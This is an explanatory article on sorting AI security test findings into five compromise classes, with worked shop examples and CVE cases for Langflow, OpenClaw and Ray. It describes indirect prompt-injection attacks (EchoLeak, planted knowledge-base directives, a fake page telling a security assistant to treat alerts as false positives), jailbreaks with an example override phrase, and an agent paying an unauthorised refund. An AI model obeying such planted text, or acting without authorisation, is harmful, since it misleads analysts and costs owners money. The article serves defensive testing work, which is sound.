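# Classifying AI security findings: control-plane, behavioural, integrity, confidentiality and agency compromise

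## What an AI security finding is and how the five classes divide them

An AI security finding is an entry in a test report that describes a weakness or failure in an AI system, the evidence for it and its consequence. Companies pay testers to attack chatbots, search assistants and automated agents before release and again after large changes, then use the findings to decide what to repair first and which team should do it. A single list of "AI vulnerabilities" doesn't help much with those decisions if it mixes an exposed administrator password, wrong advice about refunds and a leaked customer record. One way to organise the list is to sort the findings into five classes: control-plane compromise, behavioural compromise, integrity compromise, confidentiality compromise and agency compromise. *Compromise* here means the demonstrated loss of a property that the system's owner meant to preserve.

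Most of the practices in this field come from penetration testing. NIST, the US standards institute, described it in its *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (2008) as testing in which assessors mimic real-world attacks to find ways around the security features of an application, system or network. The guide sets out four phases. In planning, managers approve the test and the testers set its goals. In discovery, the testers gather information about the target and compare it with databases of known vulnerabilities. In the attack phase, they try to exploit the vulnerabilities they suspect. Reporting takes place throughout the other three phases.

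In that scheme, an attack that works verifies the vulnerability, whereas a scanner can only report that one may exist. The proof is usually some gain for the attacker, such as access to a machine, higher privileges on it, or a change in the network's security. The commonly exploited vulnerabilities the guide lists are all faults in code or configuration, including misconfigured settings, careless file permissions, buffer overflows and flaws in the core of the operating system.

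An AI system can fail without any such fault. An attacker may plant text that the model later reads, and the system then fails at its job although nobody has stolen a credential or touched a server. In *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems*, Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Raouf (2026) still require the evidence that traditional penetration testing requires, but argue that its success criterion is too narrow where a learned model shapes the outcome. They also count it as penetration when an attacker can feasibly induce behaviour that violates an *operational objective*, which is an outcome or constraint that the owner expects the system to preserve, stated precisely enough to test.

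### Findings, vulnerabilities, incidents and errors

An invented example shows how a weakness, a vulnerability, a finding, an incident and a model error differ. An online shop runs a support assistant built on a large language model, a program trained on a great deal of text to predict what text comes next. The assistant reads the shop's help articles and customers' order records, updates support tickets, and can issue refunds. Its administration page has no login. This is a weakness while only one machine in a locked room can reach the page, and it becomes a vulnerability once anyone on the internet can. A tester who opens the page, changes a setting and writes down how has a finding. If a stranger uses the page to drain the refund account, the shop has had an incident. If the assistant gives a customer the wrong opening hours when nobody was trying to make it do so, that is an ordinary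 model error.

Published definitions broadly support these distinctions, though they differ in detail. NIST's online glossary entry for *vulnerability* collects more than a dozen definitions from US government publications, most commonly describing a weakness that a threat source could exploit or trigger. The *Vulnerability* page from CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, defines the term more broadly as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy. This broader definition suits AI systems because their faults often lie in how several sound parts interact, and few owners have written down every rule they want an assistant to follow. *Building Trust* (2024) defines an AI vulnerability as a flaw in an AI system that results from an exploitable weakness and harms the confidentiality, integrity or availability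 of the affected component. It refers to the system rather than the model because such flaws tend to appear in how people use models.

The definition of an incident is stricter. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024), a taxonomy of AI security incidents, requires an event that affects one of those same properties and also leads to harm: injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of legally protected rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. By this definition, an authorised test should produce no incidents, however severe its findings. The word "finding" is also used more broadly. NIST defines assessment findings in the auditor's sense, as the outcome of checking a control, either "satisfied" or "other than satisfied", so a passed check is also a finding. Penetration testers usually use the word only for failures.

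Model errors are harder to separate from findings, because language models make mistakes even when nobody is attacking them. With conventional software, a tester can check that a discount function returns 10 when given 100, and any other number is a bug. The security firm NVISO's post *Why the pentesting playbook doesn’t fit* points out that no such check exists for a request to summarise meeting notes, since three bullet points and two paragraphs may both be correct. The tester therefore has to judge failure against the operational objective.

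Allahbakhsh and colleagues count a wrong output as a penetration finding only if an adversary with realistic capabilities induced it and it violated a defined objective. They place *behavioural susceptibility* between plain error and a penetration finding, for cases where an attacker can steer the model but has not yet made it violate an objective. In the shop, a customer who gets the assistant to answer in rhyme has exposed a susceptibility. A customer who gets it to invent a returns policy has probably produced a penetration finding, provided that the shop had made accurate returns advice an objective. A model error belongs with the people who maintain the model's quality, while a susceptibility may call for more testing or tighter limits on what the assistant can do. Allahbakhsh and colleagues advise against entries such as "the model was fooled" or "the assistant hallucinated" because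 they are too vague to show which of these happened.

### The parts of a deployed assistant

The single assistant a customer sees is a model with a lot of ordinary software around it. When a message arrives, conventional code called the *orchestration* assembles the text that the model will read. In a typical arrangement, this text starts with the *system prompt*, the shop's standing instructions about tone, scope and rules. *Retrieval* searches the help articles and order records and adds the passages that best match the question, so the model can answer from them. *Memory* adds earlier turns of the conversation, or notes the system saved from previous ones. The customer's message comes last.

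The model then produces either a reply or a request to use a *tool*, a function such as "update ticket" or "issue refund" that the orchestration can run. The orchestration runs the tool, adds the result to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the model produces a reply. *Logs* record some or all of this for debugging and audit.

A language model in this arrangement only produces text. If it writes a line requesting a £40 refund, the code that interprets the line and the permissions the shop has given the refund tool determine whether the shop pays it. The shop's staff work through the *control plane*, the interfaces and services that configure and run the whole system. It includes administration pages, deployment, credentials and the register of tools, which customers never see. Someone who can change the control plane can replace the system prompt, swap the model or add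 a tool without sending the assistant a message.

### One input for instructions and data

All the text that the orchestration assembles reaches the model as one sequence of tokens (word fragments). Developers can insert markers to show where the system prompt ends and a help article begins, but the markers are tokens too. A language model has no equivalent of the barrier that a computer's processor enforces between the operating system and a user's program. It has only the patterns it learned in training about which text to follow, so it may follow a sentence in a help article that is phrased as an order.

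*Prompt injection* exploits this. It is text that a model treats as an instruction even though the author has no authority to instruct the model. A customer can type it directly into the chat window. The injection is *indirect* when the text arrives in content that the system reads, such as a web page, an email or a ticket comment. The author then doesn't need to talk to the assistant.

Prompt injection resembles an older attack, SQL injection, which NIST lists among the results of poor input validation. In SQL injection, a web application pastes a user's entry into a database query, and the database runs any commands the entry contains. Programmers largely fixed this by sending the query and the user's values to the database separately. Sources disagree on whether a similar fix is possible for language models. NVISO reports that OpenAI's security chief considers prompt injection unsolved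 and unlikely ever to be solved completely, because models receive instructions and data in a single stream of tokens. Allahbakhsh and colleagues point to two lines of work, Instruction Hierarchy and StruQ, that try to restore an order of authority among instructions or a structural boundary between instructions and data. They conclude that separation is possible but fragile, and hard to validate over a workflow of many steps. On either view, a tester can proceed in much the same way, by assuming that some injections will get through and finding out how often and with what result.

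Indirect injection is easy to leave out of a test plan. Bahmad (2026), in *Attack surfaces and the checkpoint flow*, imagines a support bot much like the shop's. Its team attacks the chat window thoroughly and scans the replies for credentials and personal data, and every test passes. Later, an attacker with write access to the knowledge base adds a document containing a hidden directive to return sensitive identifiers. When a user asks an ordinary question, retrieval adds the document to the model's input, and the model complies. The team had tested users' messages and the bot's replies, but not the documents that retrieval adds to the input. Bahmad also cites a real case, EchoLeak, which Microsoft disclosed in June 2025. Hidden instructions in an email could reach Microsoft 365 Copilot, the company's office assistant, through retrieval and cause it to send data to addresses the attacker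 controlled, without the victim clicking anything.

NVISO cites figures from HackerOne, a platform through which companies reward outside researchers for reporting flaws. Valid prompt-injection reports rose by 540 per cent in 2025, and valid AI vulnerability reports of all kinds rose by 210 per cent. There were also more assistants to attack and more people attacking them, so the figures are a better guide to the testers' workload than to the risk to any one assistant.

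### Five classes and a sorting rule

Information security has long used three properties to describe what an attacker can damage. *Confidentiality* means that information reaches only those entitled to it, *integrity* means that data are accurate and complete, and *availability* means that the system works when its users need it. *Testing Language Model Agents Safely in the Wild* (2023) gives examples of how an AI agent, a model that can act through tools, might damage each property. The agent could put sensitive information into a search query, delete files or alter remote records, or write so many log entries that the operating system crashes.

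These properties still cover most of what testers find in AI systems, but integrity covers too many different kinds of problem. *AI Security Map* (2025), which traces the loss of each property to its consequences, singles out integrity as the one that affects many other aspects of an information system. The shop could classify false returns advice, a doctored help article and an unauthorised refund all as integrity failures, but it would fix each in a different place: the limits on what the assistant may tell customers, the write permissions on articles, and the approval step for payments.

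There are five classes of AI security finding, none of them specific to availability. *Control-plane compromise* is unauthorised control over the infrastructure that configures and runs the system. In *behavioural compromise*, an adversary steers what the model does so that the system fails its purpose, whether or not anyone breached the infrastructure. *Integrity compromise* is narrower than the classical term and covers unauthorised change to stored data, model files, memory or workflow state. *Confidentiality compromise* occurs when information reaches someone who is not entitled to it, for example through retrieval, prompts or logs. In *agency compromise*, an AI agent takes an action that nobody with authority over it authorised.

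A finding is classified by the property lost, not the technique used. This rule needs stating because other ways of sorting findings are just as natural. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes four: by how an attack arrives, what it is for, where it lands and who sends it. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) groups techniques by the attacker's objective.

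Classifying findings by attack technique can hide the harm they caused. With prompt injection, one hidden sentence in a ticket comment might lead the assistant to misstate the returns policy, overwrite a saved note, quote a stranger's address or pay out money. If the tester files all four under "prompt injection", the shop learns how the attack began but not what it lost. Different techniques can also cause the same harm. A stranger's order can leak through an injected instruction, a missing filter in the retrieval code, or a log that too many employees can open, and in each case the shop has to work out whose data escaped and who saw it. The record should still include the technique, because the repair depends on it.

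Suppose that a tester has attacked the invented shop's assistant and come back with five findings.

| Finding | What the tester demonstrated | Property lost | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | An open administration interface lets the tester change the assistant's tools | Only authorised staff configure the assistant | Control-plane compromise |
| F2 | A customer message induces false returns advice in 7 of 50 trials | Returns advice agrees with the shop's policy | Behavioural compromise |
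| F3 | A low-privilege account alters an indexed help article | Only authorised editors change the articles | Integrity compromise |
| F4 | Retrieval returns another customer's order | Order records reach only those entitled to them | Confidentiality compromise |
| F5 | The assistant issues a refund nobody authorised | Every refund has a valid authorisation behind it | Agency compromise |

In F1, the tester gained control by exploiting a misconfiguration, and the language model played no part. Any penetration tester in 2008 would have recognised this kind of finding.

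F2 is the least conventional of the five. The tester used the chat window, which the shop opens to everybody, and gained no access to anything. The *attack success rate*, the share of repeated trials in which an attack produced the defined failure, was 14 per cent (7 out of 50). The assistant gave correct advice in the other 43 trials, but F2 still counts as a finding because a real attacker could send the message again.

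In F3 the loss is complete as soon as the article changes, even if no customer has yet asked a question that brings it into the model's input. F4 may need no attacker in the usual sense. If the retrieval code fails to filter by customer, an innocent question can fetch another customer's order, and the model does nothing wrong by summarising it. In F5 every component may have worked as its developers intended. The assistant had valid permission to call the refund tool, the tool accepted the request and the payment went through, but no person or rule with authority over refunds had approved this one. The finding is F5 whether a customer talked the assistant into the refund or a planted instruction caused it.

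### Where the division comes from

The five-way division is a working scheme. No standards body appears to publish it under these names, and it has no clear originator. Allahbakhsh and colleagues make one of its main distinctions, between taking over a system's resources and steering its behaviour, but they do not divide findings into five classes. The most similar published scheme is probably *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026), a taxonomy that records the violated security property separately from the affected part of the system. Its properties include goal integrity, state and knowledge integrity, action and authorisation integrity, and confidentiality. These four come close to four of the five classes.

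That taxonomy treats infrastructure as a part of the system, not as a property. The name "control plane" also refers to a part of the system, so for the sorting rule to work, the class has to be defined by a property, the owner's exclusive authority over how the system is set up and run. If a tester can read a customer's file through an administration page but can't change anything there, the result is then a confidentiality finding, even though the page is part of the control plane. Two competent testers could easily disagree about that case if they had only the class names. A test report that uses the scheme therefore has to print the definitions and the sorting rule next to the findings, because readers can't look them up in a standard.

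## Control-plane compromise: taking over the infrastructure around the model

The term *control plane* comes from network engineering. Haleplidis, Pentikousis and colleagues (2015), in *Software-Defined Networking (SDN)*, describe it as the part of a network that decides how devices should forward packets of data and sends those decisions to the devices. The forwarding plane, or *data plane*, carries the packets as instructed. Monitoring and configuration belong to a third part, the management plane, so in strict networking usage a technician who edits a router's settings is working in the management plane rather than the control plane.

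Cloud companies use the term more broadly. *Control planes and data planes*, a guide from Amazon Web Services (AWS), traces the term to routers but applies it to the administrative interfaces customers use to create, inspect, change and delete resources. Launching a virtual server is a control-plane action, while the running server belongs to the data plane. Another AWS guide describes control planes as the machinery for making changes to a system, which is the sense that fits AI systems. When the invented shop's assistant answers a question about a late parcel, it does data-plane work, whereas choosing its model, instructions and tools is control-plane work.

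AWS also counts inspecting a resource as a control-plane action, but if an outsider can only read the settings, the finding is a confidentiality problem rather than a control-plane compromise.

### The parts of an AI system's control plane

| Part | What it does | What control of it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Inference server | Loads the model and runs it on each request | Loading a different model or stopping the service |
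| Model gateway | Passes requests from the application to one or more models, and often holds the keys to paid ones | Sending requests to another model or copying them elsewhere |
| Model registry | Stores the approved versions of each model | Marking an unapproved version as approved |
| Orchestration settings | Determine what enters the model's input and what happens to its output | Adding a source of documents or removing an approval step |
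| Service credentials | Identify one program to another | Posing as the assistant to the order database or the payment system |
| Tool register | Lists the functions that the model may request | Adding, altering or removing a tool |
| Stored system prompt and guardrail settings | Hold the standing instructions and the filters that check inputs and outputs | Changing the rules for every user |

The control plane also includes the pipeline that builds and deploys the software. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) describes misconfigurations in the build pipeline of TensorFlow, a widely used machine-learning library. An attacker could have used them to take over the machines that build the library and publish malicious releases, without interacting with any assistant that relies on it.

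Some of these parts also do data-plane work. An inference server answers ordinary requests and accepts commands to load a new model, but only those commands belong to the control plane. A tester should therefore record both the server and the function they reached.

### How control leads to the other four losses

Suppose an intruder can save changes on the shop's administration page. They could rewrite the stored system prompt so that it promises refunds after a year. The assistant would then give false returns advice to every customer who asked, which is a behavioural loss, and the intruder wouldn't have to write any clever messages to cause it. If the page also displays the credential the assistant uses to update support tickets, the intruder can copy it and alter the tickets directly, which is an integrity loss.

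The same settings may determine where the logs go and which records retrieval can search. By changing them, the intruder could breach confidentiality, either by sending conversations to an outside address or by removing the filter that limits customers to their own orders. They could also cause an agency compromise by removing the approval step from the refund tool, since the assistant might then pay refunds that nobody with authority had approved. If the intruder instead used a stolen credential to pay themselves directly, the shop would still lose the money, but no AI agent would have acted.

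An intruder with this much control can also slow the assistant down or switch it off. The report should cover this under the control-plane finding, since availability has no class of its own.

Smith and Ingram argue that attacks of this kind are often more practical than those in much of the academic literature on machine learning. In a typical academic attack, the attacker calculates a tiny change to an image that makes the model misclassify it. Someone with access to the server can alter the model's parameters instead. Their argument depends on the attacker getting that access, which is often the hard part.

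A tester who has changed one setting has not demonstrated all four losses. The administration page may hide its credentials, and the payment system may limit refunds regardless of the assistant's settings. The four losses also rarely lead to control-plane compromise. For example, a customer who persuades the assistant to give false advice gains no access to the administration page, unless the assistant has a tool that can edit its own settings.

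### Cases from Langflow, OpenClaw and Ray

Publicly known software flaws usually receive an identifier in a catalogue called CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures). Many also receive a score from 0 to 10 under CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System.

Langflow is an open-source program for building AI agents by dragging components together instead of writing code. According to Help Net Security's *RCE flaw in tool for building AI agents exploited by attackers (CVE-2025-3248)* (2025), every version before 1.3.0 had a code-validation interface that required no login and ran whatever code it received. A stranger could therefore run programs on the server where an organisation builds its agents, without involving a language model. The flaw was published on 7 April 2025, according to Aqua Security's *CVE-2025-3248* (2025). CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, added it to its catalogue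 of exploited vulnerabilities on 5 May, according to the vulnerability database GCVE (2025), so attackers had begun to use it within four weeks of publication.

The OpenClaw case is less direct. OpenClaw is an agent that people install on their own computers, where it can browse the web, manage files and execute code. Users manage it through a control page in the browser, which connects to a local service called the gateway and identifies the user with a secret token. *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, describes how the page took the gateway's address from the link that opened it, then connected to that address and sent the token without asking. To steal the token, an attacker only had to get the user to open a link containing the attacker's own address. The attacker could then use the token to connect to the victim's gateway, disable its safety controls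 and run commands, according to the University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification*. GitLab's advisory adds that users who had set OpenClaw to accept connections only from their own machine were vulnerable too, because the victim's browser made the outgoing connection. The fixed version came out on 30 January 2026, according to The Hacker News' *OpenClaw Bug Enables One-Click Remote Code Execution via Malicious Link* (2026).

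A second OpenClaw flaw is more like F1. OSV's *CVE-2026-25593* (2026) describes how any program on the same machine could write to the gateway's configuration without authenticating. One setting determined where the gateway looked for a command to run, so changing it could lead the gateway to run unauthorised commands.

Ray, the third product, spreads computing jobs across a cluster of machines, and many organisations use it to train or run AI models. MITRE's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023) describes how a remote attacker can run any code through Ray's job submission interface. Running jobs is Ray's main purpose, so this is arguably data-plane work for Ray as a product. But for a company whose models run on the cluster, the interface is part of the control plane, because anyone who can use it may be able to replace or stop those models.

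Attackers have used it repeatedly. In *ShadowRay 2.0*, Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025) report a campaign they discovered in November 2025. Attackers took over Ray clusters and added them to a self-spreading botnet, a network of hijacked machines. Their company, Oligo Security, had observed an earlier campaign by March 2024.

| Flaw | What the attacker needed | Published score | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-3248 (Langflow) | Network access to the server | 9.8 | Version 1.3.0 |
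| CVE-2026-25253 (OpenClaw) | A user who opens a malicious link | 8.8 | Version 2026.1.29 |
| CVE-2026-25593 (OpenClaw) | A program on the same machine | 8.4 | Version 2026.1.20 |
| CVE-2023-48022 (Ray) | Network access to the cluster | 9.8 | Optional token authentication from version 2.52.0 |

The ratings behind these four scores differ only in where the attacker starts and whether a user has to act. All four assume a complete loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. They don't depend on what the software is running, so an idle Ray cluster and one that serves a hospital's models both get 9.8.

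### Whether an open interface is a vulnerability

Anyscale, the company behind Ray, rejects the CVE entry. Its *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) argues that the missing login is neither a vulnerability nor a bug, because Ray exists to run whatever code its users send. Anyscale draws the security boundary around the cluster. In its view, anyone who can reach the job interface is someone the cluster's owner already trusts to run code, so the missing login gives them no extra power. Anyscale also feared that users would rely too much on a login and neglect to isolate their clusters. It conceded that reasonable people could disagree and promised to add authentication as a further layer of defence.

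But many owners don't isolate their clusters. eSecurity Planet's *ShadowRay 2.0 Exploits Ray Vulnerability to Hijack AI Clusters* reports that researchers counted more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, up from a few thousand at the time of the first campaign. Ray's growing popularity may explain much of the rise, but the figure suggests that a warning in the documentation is a weak safeguard.

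The CVE catalogue hasn't settled the matter. MITRE's entry is still published but tagged "disputed", and the 9.8 score comes from CISA's additions. In November 2025 the security company VulnCheck registered a second identifier because Ray 2.52.0 left its new token authentication off by default. NVD's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025) records that the identifier was rejected six days later because it wasn't a valid vulnerability under the vendor's security model and conflicted with the 2023 entry. CISA also labels the 2023 flaw as server-side request forgery. Bishop Fox (2023), the security firm whose advisory covered Ray, had at first swapped the identifiers of this flaw and a server-side request forgery flaw, which probably explains the label. A tester who copies a CVE entry into a report without checking its sources may copy such an error too.

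A tester can assess a deployment without resolving the dispute over Anyscale's product. If the shop ran Ray on an isolated network, as Anyscale advises, the missing login might not merit a finding. If it left the job interface open to the internet, it would have broken Anyscale's condition for safe use, and the finding would stand whatever happened to the CVE entry. The dispute does affect the repair, because the shop can't wait for a patch to behaviour that Anyscale considers intended. The first OpenClaw flaw is also a reason to test isolation. Accepting only local connections didn't protect those users, because an outsider could get in through a local browser.

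Allahbakhsh and colleagues say that an exposed service is not automatically a compromise, since a tester still has to establish that an attacker could exploit the weakness and violate a security property. But the property at stake in this class is the owner's *exclusive* authority over the system, and one could reasonably argue that the owner loses exclusivity as soon as strangers can get in, whether or not they do.

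It seems better to call the unused interface an exposure, because compromise means a demonstrated loss and an open port alone is very little evidence of one. Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVE-2023-48022 new verification tooling available*, which introduced a tool for finding open Ray ports, warns that a positive result doesn't prove that the port accepts unauthenticated traffic, or even that Ray is the program using it. By the same reasoning, the 230,000 exposed servers should not all be counted as compromised. An owner who finds an exposed interface should still check for signs of earlier use, because an interface with no login may keep no useful record of who used it.

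### Whether the prompt is a control plane

Control-plane compromise is a more useful class if the control plane excludes the prompt. If it included all text that steers the model, every successful prompt injection would be a control-plane compromise. The shop couldn't use the class to distinguish an open administration page from a prompt injection by a customer, and those two problems need different repairs. Some writers do call the prompt a control plane, because its text largely determines what the model does. The comparison has some merit, since a customer's message may override the shop's instructions, whereas an ordinary packet can't rewrite a router's forwarding rules.

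Suppose a customer gets a shop's AI assistant to ignore its system prompt for the rest of a chat. The stored prompt is unchanged, so the next customer's conversation starts from it as usual. This is steering, and it counts as behavioural compromise if it violates an objective. Now suppose an outsider edits the stored prompt. A customer might receive the same bad answer in both cases, but the second is a control-plane compromise because the outsider has used a power that the shop reserves for its staff.

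The edited prompt also affects more people and lasts longer, but these differences don't determine the class. An outsider who edits the prompt of a test copy that no customer uses has still taken control of that copy. A customer's false statement that stays in the assistant's memory for weeks, without any change to its settings, would be an integrity problem. Allahbakhsh and colleagues list prompts both among a system's computational resources and among the interfaces it deliberately exposes. Both are correct because "prompt" can mean a stored file or a customer's message.

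An unauthorised edit to the stored prompt fits control-plane compromise better than integrity compromise because the prompt configures the assistant, whereas a help article only supplies content for its answers. Calling the edit an integrity compromise is still reasonable, since the stored prompt is also data.

Sometimes the attack technique suggests the wrong class. If a customer talks an assistant into using a tool to edit its own stored prompt, the result is a control-plane compromise, even though the customer used only the chat window. In *What OpenClaw reveals about agentic AI security risks*, Ristig and Hill (2026) present a flaw called ClawJacked as indirect prompt injection, but they also write that malicious websites could use it to brute-force and hijack OpenClaw instances on visitors' machines. Brute-forcing means trying passwords or keys until one works, which requires no instruction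 to a model. On that description, ClawJacked is a control-plane compromise. Ristig and Hill also count more than 255 published security advisories for OpenClaw, many without CVE identifiers, so a tester who searches only the CVE catalogue will miss some known flaws.

### Working through F1

In F1, the tester starts outside the shop's network and has no account. They open the administration page and see the list of tools that the production assistant can use. So far, they have shown only that a stranger can read the settings. The page might belong to an abandoned test copy, or it might not save changes.

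With the shop's permission, the tester switches off the tool that looks up opening hours, since losing it for a few minutes is unlikely to hurt anyone. They then start a new customer chat, ask when the shop opens, and check in the orchestration log that the tool is missing from the list offered to the model. The log is better evidence than the assistant's reply, because a model can fail to use a tool even when it is available. The tester then switches the tool back on and repeats the check.

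The tester also registers a tool that does nothing, confirms that the entry was saved, and deletes it, because switching a tool off doesn't prove that a stranger could add one. One success is enough for each change because the administration page works the same way every time, whereas F2 needed 50 trials because the model's answers vary.

The finding might then read: "Anyone on the internet can add tools to the production assistant, or switch its existing tools off, without logging in." The evidence should include the address the tester connected from, the time and content of each change, the log entries before and after it, and confirmation that the tester restored the original settings. The report can mention unauthorised refunds as a possible consequence, but the tester hasn't demonstrated any. If the shop wants to know whether an attacker could obtain refunds this way, the tester can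 try it on a copy of the system that handles no real money and record the result separately.

The team that runs the platform should fix F1, because retraining the model would not help. The team should put a login on the page, restrict the networks that can reach it, and replace every credential it displayed. It should also compare the current settings with the last approved version and look for changes that nobody on the staff can explain, because someone else may have found the page before the tester did. After the repair, the tester should try the same changes again from the same outside address. If the page is reachable only from the staff network but still has no login, the finding remains open. An employee could still use the page, and so could an outsider who had broken into the network or who worked through the browser of someone on it, as in the first OpenClaw flaw.

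## Behavioural compromise: steering the model without breaking in

A customer may be able to get false returns advice from a shop's AI assistant by sending the right message in the chat window, without access to the administration page. Allahbakhsh and colleagues explain when a result like this should count as penetration.

An AI system can be described in three layers. The bottom layer is computational resources, such as servers, code, model files, credentials and stored data. The middle layer is *AI-governed behaviour*, which is anything the system does that a learned model materially shapes, including answers, rankings, recommendations and tool calls. The top layer is the system's operational objectives, such as giving accurate returns advice. In conventional software, explicit code determines most of the behaviour, so attackers usually change it by gaining control of a resource. A learned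 model's behaviour also depends on the text, images or sensor readings it receives, which outsiders often supply, so attackers may be able to change it without controlling a resource.

They define *AI-enabled penetration* as feasibly inducing AI-governed behaviour that violates an operational objective. This definition requires an explicit *threat model*, which states who the attacker is, what they can reach and what they can't do. The definition applies only where a learned model materially affects the outcome, so it wouldn't cover a model the shop used only to pick colours for an internal sales chart.

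### The four conditions

Suppose the shop accepts returns for 30 days, and a tester reports that the assistant promised a customer a year to return an item. The tester has to show a feasible influence path, a threat model, induced behaviour and a violated objective to call this a penetration.

An *influence path* is a sequence of actions by which the attacker could affect the behaviour. If the tester got the false promise by replacing the model file, using access the shop granted for the test, the result doesn't show whether a customer could get the same promise, because customers can't change that file. Allahbakhsh and colleagues count altering the model's parameters as an influence path only when the assumed attacker has compromised the model repository.

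Without a threat model, nobody can judge whether an attack path is feasible. The tester might report that a sentence planted in a help article changes the returns advice. If any visitor can suggest an edit that goes live at once, the shop has a serious problem. If only two senior editors can write articles, the attack needs a dishonest employee or a stolen account.

The tester also needs a comparison run without the planted sentence, to show that the sentence changed the assistant's answer. If the assistant promises a year just as often in that run, the tester has found a model error. If the planted sentence reaches the model's input and the assistant still answers "30 days", the attack has failed.

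If the planted sentence makes the assistant recommend steel kettles over glass ones, and the shop has no preference between them, the tester has shown influence, but no objective has failed. Allahbakhsh and colleagues advise owners of high-impact systems to define the objectives before testing begins. Otherwise, a tester could see a strange answer and then write an objective that it violates. Defining objectives in advance can be hard because, as they acknowledge, objectives depend on context and partly on values. Two managers might disagree about whether the assistant may mention a competitor's prices, and a tester can't settle that for them.

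### The security-operations assistant

The paper's main example is an imagined assistant in a security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's computers for signs of attack. The assistant summarises alerts and logs, looks up reports on known threats and recommends a severity rating for each incident. It can't take destructive action without human approval, but it can rank incidents, suppress duplicates and recommend closing a case, so it influences what the analysts look at. Its objective is to avoid downgrading, closing or failing to escalate a high-severity incident without sufficient evidence and an analyst's confirmation.

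The attacker can choose some of the text that the assistant reads, but has no login and can't see the system prompt or alter the model. Security tools routinely record web addresses, file names and commands that attackers picked, and the assistant may look up a web page connected with an alert. For example, an attacker registers a domain and puts up a fake software-update page with a sentence telling automated systems to treat related alerts as false positives. When an alert mentions the domain, the assistant fetches the page as evidence. If the assistant obeys that sentence, it may rate the incident as harmless, and the analysts may not look at it in time.

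Nobody has broken into the assistant here. The attacker may well have broken into another machine, since there is a real incident to hide, and the assistant's mistake lets that intrusion continue for longer.

Allahbakhsh and colleagues set the failure criteria before the test. The assistant fails if, for example, it rates the incident below the threshold for escalation, leaves signs of compromise out of its summary, or recommends closure despite the evidence. A clumsy sentence in the summary or a rating that an analyst merely disliked wouldn't count. The tester first runs the alert without the planted text, to check that the assistant escalates it, and then repeats the run with the text in place. Allahbakhsh and colleagues report no success rate for this example, so it illustrates their definition well but doesn't show how often a real assistant would obey such a page.

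They distinguish five outcomes of a test, each of which calls for a different response.

| Outcome | How it might look with the security assistant | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed penetration | The planted page causes a downgrade in repeated runs | Treat it as a risk that needs repair |
| Conditional penetration | The downgrade occurs only when an optional web lookup is on | Change the configuration, reduce permissions or add human review |
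| Behavioural susceptibility | The page alters the wording of the summary, but the alert still reaches an analyst with all its evidence | Monitor, test further or narrow the model's authority |
| Non-security model failure | The assistant downgrades the alert with nothing planted | Pass it to the people who maintain the model's quality |
| No observed penetration | None of the tested scenarios causes a downgrade | Record which scenarios the test covered |

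Confirmed and conditional penetration are hard to tell apart because almost any attack on a language model depends on the prompt, the model version and the settings. A practical rule is to check whether the condition already holds in the live system. If the optional web lookup is on in production, for example, the owner should treat the finding as confirmed. "No observed penetration" covers only the scenarios the tester tried, so it is weaker than it may sound to a manager.

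### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and adversarial inputs

A *jailbreak* differs from a prompt injection, though people often use the terms interchangeably. In a jailbreak, a user gets a model to do something that its safety rules forbid. Microsoft describes such malicious prompts as attempts by the user to circumvent safety systems to achieve a dangerous goal. The user is the attacker, and the rules that fail belong to the developer or the company running the assistant. A jailbreak doesn't necessarily affect other users, although the attacker may later harm someone with what they learned.

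Whether a text is a prompt injection depends on who wrote it and whether they had authority to instruct the model. When the injection is indirect, the person using the system is usually a victim. The analysts wanted an honest assessment of the alert, and a stranger's web page defeated that objective, which was their own organisation's. A direct injection can also be a jailbreak. If a customer tells the shop's assistant to ignore its instructions and explain how to make a poison, the message is an injection because the customer can't overrule the shop, and a jailbreak because answering would break a safety rule. If the customer tells it to ignore its instructions and grant a longer returns period, the message is only an injection.

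Adversarial inputs to classifiers needn't contain any instruction. Microsoft's severity classification for AI systems calls them *input perturbation*, which means altering an otherwise valid input so that the model produces an incorrect output. For example, a stranger might use a doctored photograph to get past a building's face-recognition lock. The target is the building's owner, who wants to admit only authorised people. The stranger hasn't told the model to do anything, so a filter that looks for suspicious commands would not help.

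All three can lead to behavioural compromise, so naming the technique doesn't spare the tester from saying whose objective failed.

### Three borderline cases

If a customer asks about returns and the assistant invents a 60-day period, this is an ordinary model error, because no adversary was involved. The case is harder to classify if the error is predictable. Another customer might notice that questions about kettles nearly always produce the 60-day answer, ask one on purpose, and use the reply to demand a late refund. On a literal reading, the influence path is then an innocent question asked with a dishonest motive. A tester who shows that a customer can trigger the error at will, at the shop's expense, probably has a finding. The tester should report what an attacker can do with the error and leave accidental cases like the first customer's to the quality team.

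A user might get the assistant to write something harmful that nobody else sees. The definition of penetration doesn't require a victim other than the user, so whether this counts as penetration depends on the objectives. A shop could reasonably decide not to care if a customer gets its assistant to write rude limericks. It would probably care about instructions for making a weapon, even if only one person read them, because they could put people outside the conversation at risk.

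In the last case, the assistant only writes a misleading summary, and an analyst who reads that an alert is a false positive closes it. Allahbakhsh and colleagues count this as an *indirect* violation because their definition covers behaviour that causes, enables or materially contributes to the failure of an objective. Excluding it would make little sense, since much of the security assistant's purpose is to produce summaries for people to act on.

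A material contribution is harder to identify, because a tired analyst might have closed the alert anyway. The paper treats human review as a control that can fail. Review is stronger when the analyst sees independent evidence and has time to challenge the summary, and weaker when the summary is the main basis for the decision. The paper leaves measuring this effect to future research, but a tester can at least record what else was on the analyst's screen. The finding remains behavioural because the analyst had the authority to close the alert and used it, though on false information. If the assistant had closed the alert without that authority, the tester would have to consider agency compromise.

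### Whether developers count these results as vulnerabilities

The large AI developers run *bug bounty* programmes, which pay outside researchers for reporting flaws. Their rules show what each company will treat as a vulnerability, and they don't match the definition above.

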